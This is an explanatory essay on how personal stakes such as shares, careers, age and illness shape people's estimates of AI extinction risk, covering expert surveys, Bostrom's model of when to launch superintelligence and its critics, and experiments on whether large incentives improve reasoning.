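# How personal stakes in an outcome affect judgement and action on AI risk

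## What a personal stake is, and what AI puts at stake

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills humanity or permanently disempowers it, so that people live on but no longer control their own future. Most of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The people who estimate this chance also have a personal stake in AI, which might kill them, make them rich, put them out of work or cure a disease they are dying of. No instrument measures AI risk, so governments, companies and individuals have to rely on human judgement. It therefore matters whether these stakes make that judgement better or worse.

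### How far informed people disagree

Researchers call a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). Published estimates range from 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026), to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another pioneer, has said 10% to 20%, but also that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

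In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction-level risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People who think the danger is small seldom attend such a summit, so these are mostly the views of people already convinced that the danger is serious. Attendees also interpreted the question's terms differently. One, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

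AI researchers at large give lower estimates. A 2023 survey asked them how likely advances in AI were to wipe humanity out or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The mean is about three times the median, which implies that a minority gave very high figures.

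O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that questions of this type hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). This much-quoted result is easy to misread. It shows which worry researchers put first, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who thinks extinction 10% likely may still name misinformation, which is already happening. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act on human values and stay under human direction, which the team counted separately from existential risk. The answers date from June and July 2024, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now.

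More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys at intervals. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Estimates are higher for less severe catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years, assuming business as usual.

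Discussion has not closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, argued for months. The two groups had incentives to persuade each other but did not converge. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a later exercise with 22 informed people, in which the concerned side put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%.

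An hour can be enough to change the estimates of people with less settled views. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard about a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares was the speaker and had co-written both the book and the study.

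Differences in wording, date and audience explain some of this disagreement. But people who have read the same arguments still disagree a lot, and each side suspects that the other's interests are the reason.

### Three kinds of stake

"Having a stake" covers several things that pull on judgement in different ways. Suppose someone holds a view *b* about AI risk, and the world turns out to be in state *w*. What that person gains or loses, *U*, is then roughly the sum of three parts:

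*U(b, w) = O(w) + A(b, w) + P(b)*

The outcome stake, *O(w)*, is what the person gains or loses depending on what happens, whatever they believed beforehand. Everyone who would die in a catastrophe has one. The accuracy stake, *A(b, w)*, is what the person gains by being right or loses by being wrong, as a bettor does. The position stake, *P(b)*, is what the person gains or loses by holding or voicing the view, whether or not it is true. The usual examples are pay, status and group membership.

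When the formula is used to compare the value of holding two different beliefs in the same world, *O(w)* is the same for both and cancels out. A farmer whose crop depends on rain has a lot at stake in tomorrow's weather, but the farmer's beliefs don't affect whether it rains. An outcome stake therefore gives a person a reason to want a particular outcome, but not by itself a reason to believe accurately. The main question about personal stakes and AI is what, if anything, turns a reason to want an outcome into a reason to believe accurately.

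The power to act can give someone with an outcome stake an accuracy stake as well. If the farmer can bring the harvest in early, a correct forecast saves the crop, so the farmer gains from forecasting accurately. The strength of the accuracy stake depends on efficacy, the chance that an action prevents the harm it is meant to prevent. Someone who can do nothing about AI risk may have their life at stake and still gain very little from estimating the risk well.

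An outcome stake can also affect belief in a worse way. A person who dreads an outcome feels relief at believing it will not happen, whether or not the belief is true, so the relief belongs in *P(b)*. When a wish steers reasoning towards a particular conclusion, psychologists call it motivated reasoning. Wishful thinking is the kind that makes a welcome outcome seem likelier than the evidence warrants.

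### Four people

The proportions of the three stakes vary widely from person to person. The table shows them for four imaginary people, all of whom might die in an AI catastrophe.

| | Outcome stake | Accuracy stake | Position stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer at an AI lab, with shares | Life, and wealth that follows the company's fortunes | When to sell, whether to stay | Job, shares not yet earned, colleagues' regard |
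| AI safety researcher | Life, and often shares too | Whether years of work go to the right problem | Funding and standing in a field that the danger called into being |
| Student aged 20 | Perhaps sixty years of life, and a whole career | What to study, how much to save | Little beyond the opinion of friends |
| Patient aged 75 with a fatal illness | The time that is left, and perhaps a cure | Very little | Almost none |

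The engineer's financial stake can be large. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the offer price, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to an estimate in Fore (2026), *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Most held less than the average. Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 results, so the value of more than half their stock depends on what happens later.

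An engineer's shares in Anthropic are mainly an outcome stake, because what one engineer thinks about extinction doesn't affect the share price. The holding can still conflict with caution, and the company appears to know this. It has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted to answering that they would not welcome this.

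Shares become a position stake when speaking up puts them at risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. He had worked there for four months, and employees' first shares vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forfeiting the shares makes it harder to attribute his warning to money, but he still had a financial interest through his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

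It isn't even obvious which view benefits the person who holds it. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read his post as a communications blunder and many others as fear marketing ahead of the share sale. If it was a blunder, voicing alarm has a downside for an employee, but if it was marketing, alarm helps the employee's shares, and the position stake has the opposite sign.

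Hubinger is also a real example of the safety researcher. In the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* adds that this was a personal estimate and that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. A researcher in this position has an unusually strong accuracy stake, because a mistake about where the danger lies could waste a career. The position stake is also strong, because a researcher who decides that the danger is small has less to gain from a field that exists to reduce it.

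People also choose careers partly based on what they already believe, which can look like bias without being motivated reasoning. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers' estimates of the risk may run low partly because of this selection. People who think a technology is likely to kill everyone may be less inclined to build it. By the same logic, they would be more inclined to go into safety work, and the two professions would then disagree even if pay had not influenced anyone's judgement.

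The student and the patient have no such jobs. The student loses little by holding either opinion. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, which Kestin and Soares cite, about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a student with either view will find others who share it. The student and the patient differ mostly in how long they can expect to live. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for rapid progress, the median expert puts a catastrophe of the size described above at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. The student, who would be 94 in 2100, is exposed to nearly all of that risk. A patient with two or three years to live is exposed to about a tenth of it, and may have more to hope for from fast progress in medicine. Yet almost nothing the patient has to decide depends on getting p(doom) right, and no employer or funder rewards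 one answer over another. If outcome stakes alone bias judgement, the effect should be clearest in the patient.

### Sharper or more biased

A stake sharpens judgement if it improves calibration or makes the search for evidence more careful. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Careful search means reading more, checking more and looking for reasons why one's first answer might be wrong. A stake biases judgement if it pushes estimates in one direction, whatever the evidence. A stake can do both, since a person may work hard to find evidence for only one side.

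Calibration can only be measured over many events, but human extinction can happen at most once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts. Asking more people does not help, because 59 forecasts of one event still test calibration on only one event. The concerned camp put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If 2100 arrives without one, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned camp 80%. The ratio is about 1.25, so an observer who began with even odds on which camp had the better estimate should move only to about 56% for the sceptics.

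People can score forecasts of nearer events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares one-year predictions with what AI systems then did. But someone who predicts next year's test results well may still be poor at judging whether superintelligence would kill people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, so the same doubt applies to them.

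Bias from a personal stake is easier to detect than the stake's effect on accuracy. An experimenter can give half of a group a reason to want a high answer, show everyone the same evidence and compare the two halves. A gap between them means the stake moved the estimates, even if nobody ever learns the right figure. To find out whether the stake made the estimates more or less accurate, the experimenter needs many cases of a danger whose outcome becomes known. Human extinction doesn't meet that condition, so most of the evidence on personal stakes comes from other dangers, such as illness. Applying that evidence to AI takes some care, because a person who misjudges an ordinary danger often finds out and can do better next time, while AI risk may offer no such correction.

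## Which way the wish to survive pulls

The wish to survive can be a reason to slow AI down or to speed it up. Delay puts off the danger and gives researchers time to reduce it. But almost everyone alive today will die within a century anyway, and a superintelligence that didn't kill them might be able to cure the diseases that otherwise would. Someone who cares only about staying alive has to weigh these two risks, and which is greater depends on their age and health, on how large the AI risk is and on how quickly it falls.

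### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI development often liken it to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks a better comparison is a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. In the analogy, humanity is the patient, and 170,000 people die every day while it waits.

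The paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. Bostrom's earlier work mostly took an impersonal view, which also counts people who might be born later, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The person-affecting view is more useful here because it comes close to what people would choose if they cared only about their own survival.

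The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let *L* be the years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, *M* the years they can expect if it goes well, and *x* the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × M > L*, which means *x < 1 − L/M*

Bostrom sets *L* at 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He sets *M* at 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if their yearly risk of death always stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Even at a 97% risk of extinction, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40.

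The threshold depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold would drop to 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were twice as good as life is now. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

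Some commenters criticised other assumptions. The model assumes that everyone gets the longer life, but the treatments might go only to the rich. Someone who expects a one-in-ten chance of getting them, and 40 more years otherwise, can expect 176 more years on average, which lowers the threshold to 77%. The model also assumes that the worst outcome is death, but AI might instead keep people alive in servitude or pain. For someone who thinks failure would be as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, the threshold falls to 49%.

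These thresholds are still high. Most of the estimates in the previous section, including the 20% given by the concerned side in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, are below even 33%. If the only options were to launch superintelligence today or never, many people who worry about AI would, by their own estimates, live longer on average with a launch today.

### How long to wait

But nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait. It assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate *d* (1/40, or 2.5%) before a launch and at a much lower rate *s* (1/1,400) after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*, and safety research shrinks it at a continuous rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person can expect to live

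*E(t) = (1 − e^(−dt))/d + e^(−dt) × (1 − p × e^(−rt))/s*

The first term is the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes at

*T = (1/r) × ln[p(d + r)/(d − s)]*

A result of zero or less means launching immediately.

A simpler rule gives nearly the same answer. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes multiplied by the chance that a launch today would succeed. With a 2.5% yearly chance of dying and an AI risk of 20%, that product is 2.5% times 80%, or two percentage points. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the risk falls by about two points in the first year, so waiting is only just worthwhile, and the best delay in the model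 is eight months.

The table gives a selection of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
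| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31.4 years where the original has 14.3. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula does give 31.4.

The model recommends short delays when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It recommends long delays when the speed is in between. The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. For a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the basic model recommends launching at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the distant centuries lose most of their value and the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. If extra years are worth less to people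 the more they already have, the best delay becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers.

Bostrom puts more weight on when the waiting happens. Researchers can probably learn more about safety once they have the actual system to study, so a pause just before deployment should improve safety more than the same pause earlier. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. If developers can also speed up the work, they launch after 1.3 years in his model instead of five. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to military programmes or less careful countries.

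### Why age matters

An average of 40 remaining years hides large differences between people. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk, and that a year's delay cuts this to 19%. Suppose also that a person cares only about living to see a successful launch. If the launch happens today, the chance of that is 80%. If it happens in a year, the chance is 81% multiplied by the probability of surviving the year. With *q* as the person's risk of dying within the year, waiting is better if

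*(1 − q) × 0.81 > 0.80*, which means *q* is below about 1.2%

Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05% to 0.08%, far below this threshold. For older people, the death rates below are derived from the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which reproduces official US figures for 2021. The table lists the average years remaining at each age, and the differences between successive ages imply the rates. The 5% rate at age 80 is a round figure, since the rates keep climbing after 76.

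| Person | Yearly risk of death | Chance of seeing a successful launch: today | In a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 25 | 0.07% | 80% | 80.9% |
| Woman aged 60 | 0.9% | 80% | 80.3% |
| Man aged 60 | 1.4% | 80% | 79.8% |
| Woman aged 76 | 3.1% | 80% | 78.5% |
| Man aged 76 | 4.4% | 80% | 77.4% |
| Aged 80 | 5% | 80% | 77.0% |

Waiting makes sense for a 25-year-old but not for an 80-year-old. The answer changes at about 65 for American women and in the late fifties for American men, or somewhat later in a year without a pandemic. A longer delay widens the gap. If waiting ten years cut the risk to 10%, the 25-year-old's chance of survival would rise to about 89%, while the 80-year-old's would fall to at most 54%, because death rates keep rising with age.

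The size of the AI risk matters as much as age. In the example, the delay removes a twentieth of the risk. If the risk were 80%, the delay would cut it to 76%, and waiting would improve the odds of survival for anyone whose own risk of dying that year was below 17%, which includes most 80-year-olds. If the risk were 1%, the threshold would be 0.05%, and even most 25-year-olds would be safer launching without the delay. So two people of the same age who want only to survive can want opposite policies because they disagree about p(doom).

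Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. The best date is earlier still if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as he thinks it may have reason to. One could object that people past 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. Bostrom replies that old age looks unattractive mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. Even among very old and sick people, most want to keep the time they have. In a 1998 study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

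The people who control a launch are unlikely to be typical of everyone it affects. Bostrom points out that if they are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may have its own reasons to wait, and the delay may never end.

### Objections to the analogy

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, according to one of its footnotes, the AI risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model also favours a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives each survivor 1,400 years of life, because average life expectancy again rises from 40 to 42 years. Most people would find this deal monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is worse, since the survivors of the deal could have descendants.

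Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. This is fair as far as it goes, but he thereby concedes that a rise in average life expectancy can't settle what a society should do. The objection has less force against the claim about self-interest. If the victims are chosen at random, each person has a 3% chance of a very long life under either arrangement, and someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

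Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the model ignores people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he expects wishes about family roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren may want to hurry for hers. That is plausible for relatives who are already alive, but not for descendants who don't exist yet, because they can't have an interest in hurrying to save anyone. Bostrom accepts that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he has put off.

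The commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. Some pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Others pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover centuries to come. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for people alive today.

The wish may not need to be strong, however. The commenter who found the error in the table also reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a purely selfish person does best with a delay of eight months and can expect 1,120 more years of life. Giving up a tenth of those years, which still leaves 1,008, allows a delay of 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%, compared with about 19% after eight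 months. Every case listed as "at once" in the original table became a delay of at least four years. The sacrifice achieves nothing where safety research makes no progress, but elsewhere in the model a small concern for posterity makes the best delay much longer.

The surgery analogy also leaves out the fact that patients agree to their operations. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks requiring literally everyone's agreement would be too much, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Kulveit had made a similar point about the patient's wishes, and Bostrom answered that one can study the trade-offs to inform a choice without saying who should make it. He added that the people who end up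 deciding will probably not be those with the best claim to decide.

This answer leaves open the question of consent, and the example by age shows why that matters. A surgeon can operate on the 80-year-old while the 25-year-old waits, but a launch of superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including people for whom it comes too early.

Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He guesses, without survey data, that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, either people value very long lives much less than Bostrom's model assumes or they are mistaken about their own interests. Häggström thinks it would be indefensible paternalism to override their wishes on the grounds that they are mistaken and take a 95% risk of killing everyone.

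Häggström also objects to how the paper presents its conclusion. The paper says that it sets future generations aside and recommends no policy, but its abstract states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery. He fears that policymakers will take the conclusion and forget the conditions. Bostrom told his LessWrong critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper more loosely than its arguments justify, Bostrom called this plausible.

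### Whether fear of ageing drives AI development

Some people who worry about AI risk believe that fear of ageing drives AI development. They argue that developers expect to die of old age, feel they have nothing to lose and see superintelligence as their best chance of escape. They suggest curing ageing first, since people with very long lives ahead of them would have more reason to be careful.

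Bostrom's model supports the suggestion up to a point. Suppose people became confident, before any cure existed, that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that 50 more years of safety research would then expose them to no more risk of death than ten years of waiting does now. But when he assumes that death rates drop to those of a healthy 20-year-old just as superintelligence becomes possible, most of the pauses the model recommends lengthen only modestly. This is mainly because the largest safety gains come early in a pause and the model discounts distant years.

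The claim about developers' motives is much weaker, because it rests mostly on speculation about what they privately feel. One commenter on Bostrom's paper observed that societies give almost no priority to greatly extending life, which would be strange if fear of ageing were such a powerful force, though developers may differ from everyone else. It is also unclear whether the wish to survive would make developers hurry. Using the example's figures, a healthy 30-year-old developer who wanted only to live should prefer to wait.

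People also have other reasons to build AI quickly, such as the glory, profit and influence that Bostrom mentions. Häggström thinks that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is pressing ahead more for glory and ambition than for money, and he worries that Bostrom's paper will give Amodei a further justification. This too is a guess about someone else's motives. If it is right, developers would be adopting the argument from survival after they had decided to go fast.

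### A patient who fears the cure

Some people already face this conflict. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, describes having a stroke at 57. He now lives with constant pain and impaired movement on his right side. He also calls himself an AI "doomer" and believes that building an AI much smarter than humans, without first learning how to give it human values, would probably lead to extinction or something worse. So he opposes AI progress but needs it for his own recovery. He already depends on AI for help with his pain, and one method he discovered is looking at green light for 90 minutes a day.

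Miller calls his position a paradox, but it may be consistent even if he considers only his own survival. He puts his risk of another stroke at a few percent a year. If every such stroke were fatal and the AI risk were only 20%, he would be in the same position as the 80-year-old in the example by age, who should hurry. But Miller thinks extinction is probable. If the AI risk is 80% and waiting a year would remove a twentieth of it, waiting improves the chance of survival for anyone with less than a 17% chance of dying that year, including Miller. He also fears some outcomes more than death, such as a second stroke that leaves him conscious, in pain and unable to move or communicate. He thinks advanced AI could inflict similar suffering on everyone.

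Miller's case is weak evidence about whether illness makes people more hopeful about AI. He has a strong reason to want AI to turn out well, and he still expects it to turn out badly. But he published a book about superintelligence, *Singularity Rising*, long before the stroke, so his views had time to settle. A patient whose fear of AI had faded after a diagnosis would also have less reason to write an essay like his.

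Miller's expectations about AI have affected a medical decision. His stroke came from a cavernoma, a cluster of fragile blood vessels, so deep in his brain that surgery would be extremely risky. He can leave it alone or have radiation treatment, which has no immediate benefit and might lower his risk over several years or fail entirely. His doctors disagree. Miller reasons that if AI is going to kill everyone, a risky treatment isn't worth having, and that if AI speeds up medicine instead, a much safer treatment could arrive within a few years. He therefore leans towards leaving the cavernoma alone.

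## Does having one's life at stake improve reasoning?

Miller has to decide about a treatment, and a better estimate of AI risk would help him decide well. One might naturally expect danger to improve reasoning in general, because people with a lot to lose from a mistake will take care to avoid one. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises: being wrong about AI risk would seriously harm a person, the prospect of that harm makes the person try harder to get the answer right, trying harder makes the answer more accurate, and all of this holds for AI risk as it does for everyday decisions.

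### Something to protect

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Something to Protect* (2008) is a well-known statement of the idea. Yudkowsky is one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and he and Soares co-wrote the book discussed at the Harvard event. The essay describes a choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average, but many people prefer the certain option and feel that one shouldn't gamble with lives. Now suppose your daughter is one of the 500. Her chance of survival is 80% with the certain option and 90% with the gamble, so you have a strong reason to do the arithmetic, even if you had always thought that rational people choose certainty.

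Yudkowsky thinks people learn to reason well when they come to care about a result more than about their favourite methods or their image of themselves as rational, because they then give up methods that fail. He says his own reasoning was merely above average until he had something terribly important to do.

But he doesn't think fear of death is enough. He writes that "more than your own life has to be at stake" before people become desperate enough to use mathematics. His evidence is that teenagers drink at parties and then drive home, which suggests that they find a threat to their lives less frightening than funny looks from their friends. So a position stake can outweigh an outcome stake, even when the outcome is death. The essay therefore gives little support to the idea that people reason better about AI because it might kill them. It supports the claim that people reason better when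 they have a cause they value above their own lives, and the main evidence for that is one man's account of his own improvement.

One commenter on the essay objected that people usually abandon reason once it threatens something they value. Another replied that anyone who wants to protect something has to see the world as it is. Who is right probably depends on whether the person can affect the outcome, since a parent who can only wait for news of a sick child may prefer not to know the truth.

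A third commenter pointed out that the calculation changes if the 500 are the last people alive. The certain option is then better for anyone who thinks a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than the certain loss of 100 people. So someone desperate enough to do the calculation can still get the wrong answer by counting only lives and leaving out the risk of extinction.

### When mistakes are cheap

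In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that people indulge in more false beliefs when they have less to lose by acting on them, a theory he calls rational irrationality. On his account, people want to be right, but they also enjoy some beliefs more than others because those beliefs are comforting, flattering or exciting. Someone who thinks the Earth began in 4004 BC still drives to work and eats dinner, so the mistake does them no harm, but someone who thinks the world will end tomorrow may quit their job and spend their savings.

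Caplan thinks that people believe whatever feels best by default, but stay alert for questions on which a mistake would hurt them and think harder about those. He doesn't suppose that they consciously calculate the harm. Some of his students get angry when he teaches that high wages can cause unemployment, but the same students don't ask for a million dollars a year when they apply for jobs.

Caplan's most striking example is Stalin. Soviet leaders let the quack biologist Trofim Lysenko drive out genetics, which did great damage to agriculture. Physics nearly suffered a similar purge, because Marxist philosophers objected to relativity and quantum mechanics. But Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, warned that there would be no bomb without those theories, and the authorities cancelled the conference that was meant to start the purge. Caplan infers that Stalin kept his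 dogmas unless being wrong threatened his power.

Caplan admits that a series of examples can't prove him right, and this example has another explanation. A bomb either explodes or fails, so the physicists could show who was right, whereas officials could blame a bad harvest on saboteurs. Stalin may have believed the physicists both because he cared more about bombs than about food and because the evidence would soon be unmistakable.

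The theory depends on how much an error harms the person who makes it, which can be far less than the total harm. Caplan imagines a mad scientist who is sure he is too brilliant to fail and releases a virus to which he is immune. Millions die, but his overconfidence does him no harm. Voters are in a similar but less extreme position. If one policy is worth *D* dollars more to a voter than another, and the voter's ballot decides the election with probability *p*, then voting for the wrong policy costs the voter only *p × D* on average. In a large election that is close to zero, so voters can believe whatever they like about policy.

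### What large rewards do to thinking

Yudkowsky and Caplan both assume that people who try harder reason better. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this on 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large rewards for correct answers. They randomly chose which students could earn a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer and which could earn $130, slightly more than the students' median monthly income.

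Each student worked on problems that people often get wrong. In one, 1% of the women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, what is the chance that she has cancer? The answer is about 7.8%, because there are so many more healthy women that most positive results are false alarms. Most people give a much higher figure. A second version of the problem used counts of women instead of percentages.

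Other students answered trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer, such as one about the prices of a bat and a ball, or chose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule held. The card puzzle had an abstract version and a version about enforcing the drinking age in a bar. The percentages below are calculated from the study's regression results.

| Problem | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct for $1.30 | Correct for $130 |
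| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trick questions | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Probability, in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Probability, in counts | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Card puzzle, drinking age | 28% | 59% | 62% |

The large bonus clearly made people try harder, but the only statistically significant improvement was on the trick questions. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and the number influenced them just as much when they could earn $130. Spending an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues had also asked 68 researchers and students familiar with such experiments to predict the results. On average, they expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

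A likely explanation is that effort helps people resist a tempting answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. Anyone who checks the obvious answer to the bat-and-ball question can see that it is wrong. A student who doesn't know how to combine the rate of a disease with the accuracy of a test can spend longer on the cancer problem without getting closer to the answer. Yudkowsky's example of the daughter is easier, since the parent only has to multiply 500 by 90% or notice that 90% is more than 80%. Estimating AI risk is much more like the cancer problem, except that there is no agreed method for it.

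Large rewards can even worsen performance. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues had 87 people in a rural Indian town play six games of memory, dexterity and problem-solving. The maximum prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group, and 400 rupees was close to a month's average spending in rural India. Players reached the highest standard in 25.6% of games when playing for the smallest prize, 22.2% for the middle one and 6.3% for the largest. In one game, a puzzle with nine metal pieces to fit into a frame, nobody playing for the largest prize was fast enough to reach that standard.

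The team then tested 24 students at MIT. Raising the maximum payment from $30 to $300 made them faster at pressing two keys in turn but worse at finding pairs of numbers that added up to ten. In a third experiment, 39 people in Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private and 0.67 with the others watching. Across the three experiments, higher stakes led to worse performance in eight of nine tasks.

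These samples are small, and most of the tasks tested skill under time pressure more than judgement. In Nairobi, where 600 students worked for the large bonus and nobody ran out of time, performance mostly stayed flat. People who forecast AI risk don't have to finish in four minutes, so choking under pressure is probably less of a problem for them than for people handling an emergency.

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies and found that payment most often had no effect on average performance. It helped when people would otherwise have given a task too little attention. In one memory task, people recalled 55% of the words worth five cents and 18% of those worth one cent. Payment made little difference when a task was very easy or very hard.

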